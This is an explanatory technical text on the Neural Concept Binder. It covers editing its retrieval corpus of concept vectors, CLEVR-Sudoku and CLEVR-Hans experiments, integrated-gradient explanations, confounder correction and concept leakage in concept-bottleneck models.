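A person can correct the Neural Concept Binder by editing its retrieval corpus, the list that pairs stored example vectors with concept symbols. This is useful when a cluster has no correct name or two clusters should have the same name. A changed entry affects every image the system processes afterwards. Finding the entries that need changing is harder, because a CLEVR model can have up to 800 concepts.

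### Four ways to examine a concept

The simplest of the four methods in *Neural Concept Binder* is to look at examples of a concept, either the exemplars in the corpus or other images whose objects received the same symbol. Looking at both helps, because the exemplars tend to be clear cases and poor matches are more likely to turn up among new images. Examples make it easy to spot a concept that mixes several shapes or colours. They are less useful when all the objects share two properties, as with the large metal objects in the earlier naming example.

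A person can also compare two concepts, for instance to find out why an object received H5 and not H1. The system gives an object the symbol of the nearest stored vector, which is why the object in the earlier example with three stored vectors received symbol 10. Distances mean little to most people, so the system shows examples of both concepts and the person looks for a visible difference. Symbols 9 and 10 both stand for purple, so their examples would show no obvious difference, which suggests that they should be one concept. The clusters may still differ in something hard to see in small pictures, such as a slight change in lighting.

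The third method redraws an object with a different concept. The system replaces one block of the object's slot with a stored vector and passes all the blocks to the decoder, which produces a new image. Stammer and colleagues did this with block 2 of a CLEVR-Easy model. The object's shape changed when the new vector came from a different concept and stayed the same when it came from the same concept. The swap within a concept is a useful control, because a change in shape there would have meant that the block contains shape differences its symbols do not record.

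Swaps can help tell apart properties that usually occur together. If nearly all the large objects in a collection are metal, a person can put the vector thought to encode "large" into a small rubber object and see whether the object grows or becomes shiny. But a decoder that has rarely seen large rubber objects may draw both changes, whatever the block encodes. An unchanged picture is also hard to interpret, because several blocks can encode the same attribute. One CLEVR model has concepts that include grey in four blocks, so replacing one block might leave a grey object grey. The picture also shows only how the decoder uses a block, and a classifier that reads the symbols may use the same block differently or ignore it.

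Finally, a person can compare the distances between concepts. The stored vectors for the two purples are 0.22 apart, while the entry for symbol 2 is 1.13 from one and 0.92 from the other. A block with 50 concepts has 1,225 pairs, so sorting them by distance is a much faster way to find likely duplicates than comparing pictures of every pair. A small distance doesn't prove that two concepts are duplicates, because different colors such as red and orange may also be close together.

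Distances can also reveal a more serious problem in the encoder. If it gives a cube and a cylinder nearly the same vector in the shape block, no choice of symbols will separate them reliably.

### Merging, deleting and adding

Each corpus entry is a pair (e, v) of a vector and its symbol, and three edits are possible:

- To merge concept m into concept b, one replaces v with b in every pair where v = m.
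- To delete concept m, one removes every pair where v = m. One can also remove a single misplaced exemplar.
- To add an example ê to concept m, one appends the pair (ê, m). A new concept gets the next free number.

In the three-vector example, symbol 9 has the entry (0.1, 0.9), symbol 10 has (0.3, 0.8) and symbol 2 has (0.9, 0.1). The table shows how each edit affects the object at (0.25, 0.7) and another at (0.55, 0.5).

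| Corpus | Object at (0.25, 0.7) | Object at (0.55, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 | 10 |
| Symbol 10 merged into 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Symbol 10 deleted | 9 | 2 |
| New symbol 11 added at (0.6, 0.5) | 10 | 11 |

Relabelling symbol 10 as 9 changes the first object's concept from 10 to 9 without any retraining. The object's vector, the stored vectors and the encoder stay the same.

Deleting symbol 10 has the same effect on the first object but not on the second. The second object is at a distance of 0.39 from the entry for symbol 10, 0.53 from that for symbol 2 and 0.60 from that for symbol 9. Without the entry for symbol 10, the object is assigned to symbol 2, which stands for a different colour. Merging keeps the entry, so both objects stay purple. Merging is therefore safer than deletion for duplicates.

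Adding an entry also affects objects other than the one it came from. Every vector closer to (0.6, 0.5) than to any other entry now gets the new symbol 11. If the second object really is purple, the addition has created an error.

Deletion needs special rules because the system always returns the nearest symbol. If a person deleted nine of a block's ten concepts, every object would receive the remaining symbol, and the block would no longer distinguish between objects. Stammer and colleagues avoid this by giving the nine unwanted concepts one shared symbol, so that the block still records whether an object has the concept that was kept. If the person deletes all ten, every object gets the same symbol. The block then carries no information, but it stays in place so that the code keeps the same length.

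These edits take little effort, but they can disrupt a program that already uses the symbols. After symbol 10 is merged into symbol 9, a rule that tests for symbol 10 will never apply again, so someone has to rewrite the rule or retrain the program on the new codes. The original corpus is also worth saving, because the merged list no longer records which vectors belonged to which symbol.

### When the encoder needs changing

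An edit to the corpus can only regroup vectors that the encoder already produces. If a purple cube and a blue cube have the same vector in every block, no merger, deletion or addition can separate them. Giving them different vectors requires fine-tuning the encoder, which means training it further to change its weights. The training signal could come from a few labels, pairs of images that share a concept, or the symbols themselves once a person has checked them.

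Fine-tuning the encoder is a much larger intervention. Merging two purples doesn't affect the other colours or blocks, whereas changing the encoder's weights can move the vectors of every object in every block. The corpus entries came from the old encoder, so one would have to recompute them and might also have to cluster and name them again. Stammer and colleagues describe fine-tuning as an option but tested only edits to the corpus, saying that other researchers had already studied how to revise an encoder.

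### Sudoku with pictures of objects

To measure whether edits help, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Sudoku, in which pictures of CLEVR objects replace the digits. Each digit has its own combination of attributes, so every 1 in a puzzle might be a yellow sphere. These combinations change from puzzle to puzzle, so each puzzle comes with one, three, five or ten example pictures per digit. In the CLEVR-Easy version only shape and colour matter, while the CLEVR version also uses size and material. No picture occurs twice in the same puzzle.

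The puzzles are fully synthetic. AIML-TUDA's download page, *CLEVR-Sudoku*, lists six subsets of 1,000 puzzles each, covering both versions with 10, 30 or 50 empty cells. Most of the experiments use 30 empty cells, which leaves 51 cells with pictures.

The Neural Concept Binder turns the example pictures into rows of symbols. A decision tree learns from these rows which symbols go with which digit, then assigns a digit to each of the 51 pictures in the grid. A conventional Sudoku program completes the grid by ruling out impossible digits, trying one that remains, and backtracking if it reaches a contradiction. To reduce the influence of chance, the researchers trained ten trees for each puzzle and averaged the results.

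A single misread picture will make the program either find no solution or fill in the grid incorrectly, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution and that solution has a different digit in the misread cell. If errors were independent, a system that read 99 per cent of pictures correctly would get all 51 right in about 60 per cent of puzzles (0.99⁵¹), and one that read 95 per cent correctly would do so in only 7 per cent.

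The same thing happens with ordinary handwritten digits. In a Sudoku test described in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024), a network read 99.6 per cent of the digits correctly and passed its readings to a solver. Together they solved only 67.8 per cent of the puzzles, because the solver could not revise a misreading.

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) uses a different solver, which applies the rules of Sudoku to correct readings that conflict with them. It corrected 20 per cent of the grids and solved 93.3 per cent overall. CLEVR-Sudoku scores therefore depend on the solver as well as on the concepts. The Neural Concept Binder could give such a solver second choices for each digit, since it computes the distance from each block to every stored entry, but the experiments pass on only one digit per picture.

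#### Errors come in groups

The errors in the experiments were far from independent. On CLEVR-Easy with three examples per digit, a slot attention system trained on the true attributes misread 5.25 per cent of the pictures. If these errors had been independent, it would have solved 6 per cent of the puzzles, but it solved 40 per cent. Differences between its three training runs can't explain the gap, because their error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. The errors must have been concentrated in some of the puzzles.

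The design of the test makes this likely. Each puzzle has its own trees, and a tree that learns the wrong rule for one digit can misread all five or six cells that contain it. Some puzzles also happen to include two kinds of object that the encoder confuses, while others include only one.

Results on puzzles with other numbers of pictures support the same conclusion. With five examples per digit, the supervised system solved 39 per cent of CLEVR-Easy puzzles with 71 pictures and 48 per cent of those with 31. If its errors had been independent and had occurred at the rate measured on puzzles with 51 pictures, it would have solved about 3 and 21 per cent.

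### What the edits achieved

Stammer and colleagues compared the unedited system with two edited versions, one based on GPT-4's descriptions of the pictures and the other on a simulated person. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, followed by the standard deviation over training runs.

| System | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
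|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised slots | 35.2 ± 5.6 | 44.4 ± 2.5 | 54.9 ± 6.0 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Systematic Binder, discretised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Concept Binder, unedited | 6.1 ± 4.4 | 63.2 ± 27.5 | 0.01 ± 0.0 | 38.2 ± 27.0 |
| Edited with GPT-4 | 34.6 ± 43.5 | 61.8 ± 26.1 | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 20.1 |
| Edited by a simulated person | 54.4 ± 37.4 | 70.1 ± 21.5 | 3.2 ± 4.6 | 49.0 ± 37.1 |
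| Same edits, poor models left out | 50.8 ± 45.4 | 70.4 ± 26.4 | 4.8 ± 4.8 | 72.7 ± 19.5 |

Stammer and colleagues summarise the results with ten examples as about 50 per cent for the unedited system and 61 per cent for the supervised one. These figures are averages over the two versions of the puzzle. The unedited system was 19 points ahead on CLEVR-Easy but 39 points behind on CLEVR.

The discretised Systematic Binder is a weak baseline in the puzzle test. It misread 87 to 89 per cent of the pictures, about the same as random guessing among nine digits (88.9 per cent). The same kind of code predicted single attributes of CLEVR-Easy objects with 78 per cent accuracy from 50 labelled examples, so the puzzle test seems to suit it especially badly. Its score of zero is therefore poor evidence of how much hard binding contributes.

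#### The simulated person

The "human" edits came from a program. Stammer and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true attributes from the concept symbols, then deleted the concepts that the tree had hardly used. The main text describes both editors as judging concepts from example pictures, but according to the appendix, the program didn't use pictures. It also only deleted concepts, so the experiment didn't test the effect of merging two concepts for purple.

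These results are best read as an estimate of what well-informed deletions can achieve. A tree trained on true attributes can measure how much each concept helps to predict them, whereas a person looking at a page of pictures would have to guess and might keep a useless concept because its examples look alike.

The deletions helped most on CLEVR-Easy with one example per digit, where they cut the error rate per picture from 23.6 to 4.9 per cent. In that setting, the tree that reads the puzzle learns from only nine rows of symbols. Almost any block will separate some of those rows by accident, including a block that encodes position, and a rule based on position will fail on the next picture. Removing irrelevant concepts leaves fewer accidental rules to find. With ten examples per digit, the tree can learn that position doesn't matter, so the deletions help less.

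On CLEVR with one example, even the edited systems solved almost nothing. A single picture of a small red metal cube doesn't show which alternatives to red, small, metal or cube will stand for the other digits, and the tree has to choose its rules using only nine such pictures.

#### GPT-4's edits

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, described each example object, and a fixed rule determined the edits by comparing the descriptions. The rule deleted a concept if its examples had no property in common, and merged two concepts if all their examples shared a property.

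This rule leaves little room for mistakes. The prompt allows up to 25 objects in one image. If GPT-4 named the relevant property correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, all 25 descriptions would be right for only 60 per cent of concepts, and the rule would delete up to 40 per cent of the good concepts. Requiring agreement among 90 per cent of the examples would avoid most of these deletions.

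The wording of the prompt may have caused further errors. The published example prompt describes every object as reflective and asks GPT-4 to ignore reflectivity, which is the most visible difference between metal and rubber in CLEVR. If the researchers used the same wording for CLEVR, GPT-4 would have had difficulty recognising concepts for material.

GPT-4's descriptions led to far more deletions than the simulated person made on CLEVR, but fewer on CLEVR-Easy. On CLEVR, GPT-4's edits raised the share of solved puzzles from 12.4 to 16.2 per cent with three examples per digit, but lowered it from 26.6 to 21.8 per cent with five and from 38.2 to 27.8 per cent with ten. Stammer and colleagues attribute the losses to inconsistent descriptions, which removed or merged useful concepts. A tree trained on many examples could have used those concepts and ignored the useless ones without any edits.

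GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. A better model would describe the objects more consistently, but under the rule an occasional mistake would still cause a deletion.

#### Large differences between runs

The standard deviations in the table are large because results varied widely between training runs. On CLEVR-Easy with one example, GPT-4's edits raised the average from 6 to 35 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from one of the three runs. An average of 34.6 with a standard deviation of 43.5 is possible only if one run solved about 96 per cent of the puzzles and the other two solved less than 8 per cent each.

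The published figures also make it possible to recover individual runs after the simulated person's edits. On CLEVR with ten examples, the average was 48.97 per cent for all three runs and 72.68 per cent without the poor models. If the researchers left out one run, it solved

3 × 48.97 − 2 × 72.68 = 1.55 per cent

of the puzzles. The standard deviation of 19.53 for the remaining two then gives 53 and 92 per cent. Together, these three results reproduce the published standard deviation for all runs, which confirms the assumption.

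Stammer and colleagues write that a person can easily recognise poor models from the distances between their concepts. On CLEVR, the excluded run was indeed very poor, and deleting concepts had not fixed it. On CLEVR-Easy, the same calculation gives 69 per cent for the excluded run and 44 and 97 per cent for the two that were kept, so inspecting the distances led to the middle run being dropped and the worst being kept. A fault visible in the distances does not necessarily affect performance on the puzzles, which makes the distances an unreliable way to choose a model.

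The size of the benefit from editing remains uncertain because there were only three runs per dataset. The simulated person's edits raised the average in all eight combinations of dataset and number of examples. The edited and unedited versions also use the same trained encoders, so the comparison is fairer than the overlapping ranges suggest. Still, one average of 49 per cent came from individual results of 2, 53 and 92, so it is a poor prediction for a new model.

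#### Tests with real people

A real user would face a more tedious task than either editor. Viewing 25 examples for each of 800 concepts means looking at 20,000 small pictures. At half a minute per concept, this would take nearly seven hours, not counting comparisons or swaps. Sorting by distance and skipping uninformative blocks would shorten the work, but the Sudoku results don't show how much people would miss.

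The problem extends to concept-based models in general. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and described systematic tests of interventions with real users as "still scarce". Three of the four researchers behind the Neural Concept Binder also co-wrote the survey. Knab and colleagues add that researchers often simulate the feedback used to debug a model, and that existing user studies tend to test whether concept names make sense rather than whether people can use the explanations to fix anything. They also warn that methods that discover their own concepts can produce hundreds or thousands of them, which makes them hard to inspect.

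### Dividing positions into left and right

Position is a good test of adding concepts because it has no natural clusters. For a task that only requires knowing which half of the image an object is in, Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who had already identified the position block and edited it in two ways. In the first, the user merged each of the block's existing concepts into either "left" or "right". In the second, the user replaced the block's whole corpus with the vectors of 5 or 20 selected example objects.

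Both edits made it easy for a classifier to recover left and right from the symbols. The encoder had already represented position, but the original clusters divided it unhelpfully. The result comes from a single training run, and Stammer and colleagues present it as an illustration.

Merging existing clusters and supplying new examples place the boundary between "left" and "right" differently. Suppose the position block held one number, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. If an existing cluster covered everything from 0.4 to 0.6, merging it into "left" would misplace the objects between 0.5 and 0.6, and merging it into "right" would misplace those between 0.4 and 0.5. New examples avoid the old cluster boundaries, but the accuracy of the new boundary depends on which examples the user picks. With left examples at 0.2 and 0.4 and right examples at 0.7 and 0.9, the boundary lies at 0.55,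 halfway between the closest two. Adding a left example at 0.48 and a right example at 0.52 would move it to 0.50. A few examples near the middle of the image are therefore more useful than many near the edges.

Replacing the corpus also takes less work, since the user chooses a few objects instead of judging up to 50 clusters. However, the block can then distinguish only left from right. A user who later needs "top" and "bottom" would have to build another corpus from the encoder's vectors.

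### Mistaken and malicious edits

The losses after GPT-4's edits on CLEVR show that edits can do damage by accident, but someone could also make harmful edits on purpose. Relabelling the entry at (0.3, 0.8) with symbol 2, for example, would make the system treat many purple objects as another colour and would affect every program that uses the symbols. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that people can detect and limit such manipulation by inspecting the concepts.

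Inspection would probably expose a crude change, because purple objects would appear among the examples of symbol 2 and the relabelled vector would be 0.92 away from that symbol's other entry. But a careful attacker could add one vector close to the border between two concepts, where it would change the symbols of only a few objects. The vector need not come from an image, so there might be no picture to inspect unless someone passed it through the decoder.

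Because the corpus is a list, a user can keep a copy and compare it with the current version entry by entry. This reveals every change, however small, and is a more reliable safeguard than looking through 800 concepts. Testing both versions on the same labelled images would then show which objects received different symbols and whether the new symbols are better. The same test would catch honest mistakes. On CLEVR with ten examples per digit, it would have shown that the share of misread pictures rose from 4.5 to 7.2 per cent after GPT-4's edits, and the user could have restored the old list.

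## Explaining and correcting a classifier through its concepts

Editing the retrieval corpus can fix a symbol that groups the wrong objects. But a classifier can also give wrong answers when all its symbols are right, because it has learned to rely on the wrong ones. If every large cube in the training images of one class is grey, a rule that tests for grey works as well as one that tests for cubes, and training accuracy doesn't show which the classifier has learned. Researchers call relying on the wrong symbols in this way "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around him.

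### CLEVR-Hans3

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a set of CLEVR images with this kind of flaw built in. The set has three classes, each defined by two objects, and two of the classes have a confounder.

| Class | Objects that define the class | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
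| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube of class 1 can have any colour and the small sphere of class 2 can be metal or rubber. The images also contain other objects, but never the complete combination that defines another class. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. Because the validation images have the same confounders as the training images, a classifier that does well on the validation images but badly on the test images has probably learned a confounder.

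A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them confounded. Some of its rules involve the positions of objects or the number of objects of a certain kind.

### A classifier that works on a table of objects

Unlike the Neural Concept Binder, which Stammer and Kersting later helped build, the earlier Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner uses concepts that people have labelled. Its first part is the supervised version of slot attention, pretrained on the original CLEVR images. This part turns an image into a table with one row per object. Each row contains the object's position and an entry for each of CLEVR's fifteen concepts. For shape, size and colour, the system sets the most likely concept to 1 and the others to 0.

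The second part is a set transformer, an attention network that computes the probability of each class from the table. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the rows, which is useful because slots have no fixed order.

### Integrated gradients

To find out which entries of the table influenced an answer, Stammer and colleagues used integrated gradients, a post-hoc attribution method that other researchers had developed for inputs such as pixels. It compares the actual table z with a baseline z̃, for which they chose a table of zeros. The importance of entry j is

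IGⱼ(z) = (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(z̃ + α(z − z̃))/∂zⱼ dα,

where g is the classifier's output for a class. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes steadily from the baseline to the real table. The formula averages the effect of a small change in entry j along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that entry. The researchers then keep only the positive scores.

A small example shows why the method averages over a path. Suppose a classifier recognises an object if it is grey or a cube, or both. With x for grey and y for cube, its output is

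g = x + y − xy.

For a grey cube, x and y are both 1. The gradient with respect to x is 1 − y, which is 0 here, and the gradient with respect to y is also 0. Judging by these gradients alone, neither concept matters. But along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each entry is 1 − α, which averages 0.5. Grey and cube therefore each get a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the grey cube and the baseline, as scores from this method always do.

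If the classifier instead requires the object to be both grey and a cube, its output is g = xy. The gradients along the path are now α, which also averages 0.5. The scores are therefore the same as for "grey or cube", so they show which concepts contributed but not whether the classifier requires both or just one.

With a baseline of zeros, the method also gives absent concepts a score of 0, because an entry of 0 makes the first factor in the formula 0. A classifier might recognise class 3 partly because the image contains no cube, but the explanation would list only concepts that are present.

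### Penalising reliance on a concept

Once the scores reveal that the classifier relies on grey, a person can mark "grey" as irrelevant and train the classifier again with a penalty. For this kind of feedback, Stammer and colleagues added a term from earlier work by Ross and colleagues to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L(classification) + λ Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id × ∂/∂z_id Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)².

A_id is 1 if the person marked entry d of image i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only marked entries contribute to the penalty, which is large if a small change in one of them would change the predictions.

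For instance, suppose a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, and increasing the "grey" entry raises the pre-softmax score of class 1 at a rate of 1. The log-probability of class 1 then rises at a rate of 0.1, and the log-probabilities of the other two classes each fall at a rate of 0.9. These three rates sum to −1.7, so the penalty is 2.89λ. The penalty would be zero if the classifier's predictions did not depend on grey.

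One such instruction can cover the whole data set, since grey is irrelevant to all three classes. The instruction "not grey" raised the concept learner's accuracy on the class 1 test images from 53.0 per cent without feedback to 83.5 per cent.

The average over all three classes rose much less, from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent, which Stammer and colleagues call a minor advantage. For the average to rise so little, accuracy on classes 2 and 3 must have fallen, from an average of about 96 per cent to 83. The correction removed most of the errors it targeted but caused nearly as many in these two classes, where grey had not been a problem.

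#### Supplying the correct rule

Their main experiment used more informative feedback. A simulated user who knew the true rules marked the concepts that should matter in every training image, such as "large" and "cube" for the cube in class 1. The penalty was the squared difference between these marks and the integrated gradients, so it pushed the classifier towards the right concepts as well as away from grey. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary image network with and without feedback on image regions. To give this feedback, the simulated user outlined the relevant objects, and the penalty was the squared difference between the outlines and a heat map of the image regions important to the network.

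The table shows average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent.

| Model | Feedback | Hans3 validation | Hans3 test | Hans7 validation | Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image network | Relevant regions | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Concept learner | None | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Concept learner | Relevant concepts | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

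On CLEVR-Hans3, feedback on concepts raised test accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, while feedback on regions raised it by only 0.4. Feedback on regions improved the heat maps, which then clearly highlighted the relevant objects. But the outline of a grey cube contains both its colour and its shape, so this feedback can't direct the network to only one of them.

Stammer and colleagues found the same difficulty with handwritten digits when each digit had a characteristic colour in training. An image network classified all the training digits correctly but only 23 per cent of the test digits, which had other colours. Its heat map for a misread zero correctly covered the zero but did not show that the network was using the colour.

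The results are less one-sided on CLEVR-Hans7, where feedback on regions gained 4.8 points and feedback on concepts gained 4.0, although the concept learner had fewer errors left to correct. Feedback on regions can help when a network relies on the wrong objects, so the advantage of concepts depends on whether the confounder is in the same place as the relevant attribute.

Two features of the experiment favour the concept learner. Its slot attention was trained with labels for every object in CLEVR, while the image network had only class labels, which may explain much of the concept learner's lead before any feedback. The simulated user also effectively gave the set transformer the complete rules, and a person who knew those rules could write a program to apply them to the table. The result shows that concept feedback can change what a network relies on, but a more realistic user would notice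 one wrong concept at a time, as in the test with "not grey".

Most errors that remained after the correction came from perception. When the researchers gave the set transformer the true concepts instead of slot attention's predictions, its corrected version classified the test images almost perfectly. The explanations' average distance from the true rules also fell by 73 per cent on CLEVR-Hans3. On CLEVR-Hans7, the reduction was only 29 per cent for two classes whose rules involve counting objects, possibly because the set transformer is poor at counting.

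More varied training data can weaken a confounder without any feedback. The three classes of CLEVR-Hans3 also appear in CLEVR-Hans7, and all the models recognised them better there. Stammer and colleagues suggest this is because large grey cubes appear in images of more classes, which makes grey a less reliable sign of class 1.

### Explanations from unlabelled concepts

In *Neural Concept Binder*, the researchers converted each object's symbols into a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per concept symbol, and trained a set transformer on these rows. They then used integrated gradients to score symbols such as C4. Because the symbols had no labels such as "grey", a person had to find out what they meant.

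To explain a whole class, the researchers removed the negative scores, added up the rest over all images of the class and normalised the totals within each block. They kept symbols with a normalised score above 0.25. If normalising means dividing by the block's total, three symbols with totals of 6, 3 and 1 would get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two would be kept. A position block with importance spread evenly over 20 symbols would contribute none, since each would score 0.05. The threshold makes the explanation short but hides how much the kept symbols differ in importance.

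The published explanations are for a version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which each class rule concerns a single object.

| True rule | Symbols above the threshold | Meaning found by inspection | Person's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, grey cube | C4, H5, K5, O13, P6 | Grey; red or grey; large; grey; grey | "A large gray object" |
| Small, metal cube | B4, D4, H1, I1, K1 | Cube; small; small; small; small | "A small cube" |
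| Large, blue sphere | B1, C7, H4, O1, P2 | Sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

H5 stood for "large" in the earlier naming example, but in this model it covers red and grey objects. The numbers have no fixed meaning, so people have to inspect the concepts again for each trained model.

The summaries are simpler than the symbols they describe. Four symbols include grey and four others mean small. Block H has symbols for red or grey, for small, and for blue, so it doesn't separate colour from size. The original table also joins the symbols with "and", although integrated gradients can't distinguish "and" from "or". Because C4, O13 and P6 all mean grey, one of them may be enough for the classifier.

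#### Is "a large gray object" a bad explanation?

The true rule for the first class is "large, gray cube", but the explanation leaves out "cube", probably because the classifier didn't need it. The Neural Concept Binder did have a symbol for cubes, since B4 appears in the explanation of the second class. If the images contain only the objects in the table, every large grey object is a cube, because the other two classes consist of small cubes and blue spheres. Being large and grey is then enough to identify the first class, so training doesn't reward the classifier for also checking shape.

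The other two explanations fit this account. The second omits "metal" and the third omits "large", neither of which is needed to separate the classes. "Small" and "sphere" would be enough on their own. The classifier may therefore have learned even less than the summaries suggest, or it may use several concepts where one would do.

However, the paper doesn't make clear whether these images contain other objects, as they do in the original CLEVR-Hans3. If they do, an image of the second class could include a large grey sphere, and a classifier that only tested for a large grey object would misclassify it. The cube could then be missing because of a fault in the explanation. For instance, its score may have fallen just below the threshold.

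A direct test would be to replace the cube symbol in the encoding of a large grey cube with the symbol for a sphere and run the classifier again. If the probability of the first class stays the same, the explanation is faithful. If it falls, the classifier uses shape, which the explanation omits. *Neural Concept Binder* doesn't report such a test, so the short rule is a plausible but unestablished account of what the classifier learned.

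If the explanation is faithful, anyone planning to use the classifier on images with large grey spheres can tell from the omission that the classifier is likely to mistake these images for the first class.

### Setting grey to zero

The researchers also trained a classifier on a confounded version, again with rules about single objects. The large cubes of class 1 were all grey in training and had arbitrary colours in the test. The classifier's accuracy was 99.22 per cent on the confounded validation images and 79.29 per cent on the test images.

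The classifier did not rely on grey alone. If the three classes were equally large and accuracy on the other two stayed at 99 per cent, it must have classified about 39 per cent of the class 1 images correctly. Only about one in eight of the cubes in those images would be grey by chance, so the classifier must have identified some of the others by size or shape.

*Neural Concept Binder* corrects this classifier in two ways. The first uses the penalty on explanations to discourage the classifier from relying on the symbols for grey. The second sets the entries for all grey symbols to zero and retrains the classifier on the changed rows. The paper reports that the penalty significantly reduced the effect of the confounder and that setting grey to zero worked even better, but it shows the gains only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Both the explanations and the corrections come from a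 single model. Other models might respond differently, since results in the Sudoku experiments varied widely between training runs.

Setting an entry to zero is simpler than adding a penalty. The penalty requires gradients of gradients, and it competes with the classification loss, so someone has to choose λ. A zero guarantees that the classifier can't use that entry. But the zero applies to every class, whereas a penalty can be limited to the classes in which grey is irrelevant.

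The zeros do not completely hide which objects are grey. If objects of the other seven colours keep their symbols, an object without a colour symbol must be grey, and a network could learn to use the missing symbol as a cue. Preventing this would require setting all the colour symbols to zero, but class 3 would then lose "blue". Deleting a symbol with a mixed meaning also removes information about other objects. In the model behind the explanations, H5 covers red as well as grey, so removing it would also remove information about red objects.

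### Correcting concepts at test time

Retraining changes a classifier's rule, whereas test-time intervention, which Koh and colleagues studied in concept bottleneck models, corrects a concept in one image, as when a radiologist overwrites a mistaken prediction of a bone spur. If a classifier wrongly rejects a large red cube because it isn't grey, its concepts may all be correct, leaving nothing for intervention to correct. Changing "red" to "grey" would produce the right answer only by making the concept wrong, but it would show directly that the answer depends on the colour.

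A person can't check every concept when a classifier uses hundreds of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cite several studies from 2023 which found that some corrections help much more than others. A less uncertain concept can be the better one to check if it has more weight in the final score. Suppose concept A has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, while concept B has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 3. Checking A will change the score by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, whether or not A is present. Checking B will change it by 0.3 if B is present and by 2.7 if it is absent. The average change from checking B is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.54, so B is the better choice if there is time for only one check.

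Other work tries to reduce the number of corrections a person has to make. Steinmann and colleagues (2023) developed a way for a model to reapply earlier corrections, so that a person doesn't have to fix the same mistake repeatedly. In 2024, two groups proposed ways to extend a correction to related concepts. If a person changes "red" to 1, for example, such a model could also lower "grey". These methods can also spread an error if the correction was wrong or fits only the first image.

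All of these methods assume that a more accurate concept leads to a better answer. Koh and colleagues already found exceptions in some models, and leakage is a major reason for them.

### How a concept score can hide a second attribute

Suppose a model has only one named concept, "red", and must decide whether an object is a cube. The true value of "red" is useless for this, since cubes and spheres are red equally often. But the concept network gives cubes slightly higher "red" scores than spheres of the same color, whether that color is red or blue.

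| Object | Score for "red" | Answer from the score | True value of "red" | Answer from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.95 | Cube | 1 | Cube |
| Red sphere | 0.85 | Sphere | 1 | Cube |
| Blue cube | 0.15 | Cube | 0 | Sphere |
| Blue sphere | 0.05 | Sphere | 0 | Sphere |

The classifier learns to answer "cube" for scores above 0.9 and for scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which makes all four answers right. The difference of 0.1 between the scores of a cube and a sphere of the same colour encodes shape, although the concept is named "red". The concept still seems perfect, because rounding the scores gives the correct colour every time.

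This undermines the explanation. "Red" is the only input, so integrated gradients assign it all the importance, and a reader would conclude that the classifier identifies cubes by their colour. It also undermines interventions. If a person replaces the scores with the true values, the classifier receives 1 for the red sphere and outputs "cube", and receives 0 for the blue cube and outputs "sphere". Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent even though every correction was right.

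*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the true concepts allow:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0).

In the example, Λ = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The measure can miss leakage in a weaker model. If the true concepts allow 90 per cent accuracy and a model reaches 85, Λ is 0, even if some of the model's correct answers depend on hidden information.

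In a known example with real images, a classifier must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a version in which the classifier receives scores for only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, the true concept values determine the answer for 3 and 4 but leave a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly for the other eight digits, so the best possible accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. Any accuracy above this must come from leakage. Leakage can occur without any special training, because a digit that looks a little like a 3 gets a slightly higher score for 3 than one that doesn't.

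According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage has three common causes: codes that can hold more than the labels describe, too little weight on the concept labels in training, and a list of concepts that omits something the task requires. The example with "red" has all three, since the score has room for decimals, the training lets the network use them, and the concept "cube" is missing. Giving the concept labels more weight reduced leakage in that paper's experiments but never eliminated it.

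### What discrete codes prevent

Rounding the scores for "red" to 0 or 1 completely removes the shape information hidden in them. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent, making it obvious that the list of concepts is incomplete. This is the main argument for discrete codes, but it doesn't hold in every case. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites earlier findings that leakage also occurs, to a lesser extent, when concepts are restricted to 0 and 1.

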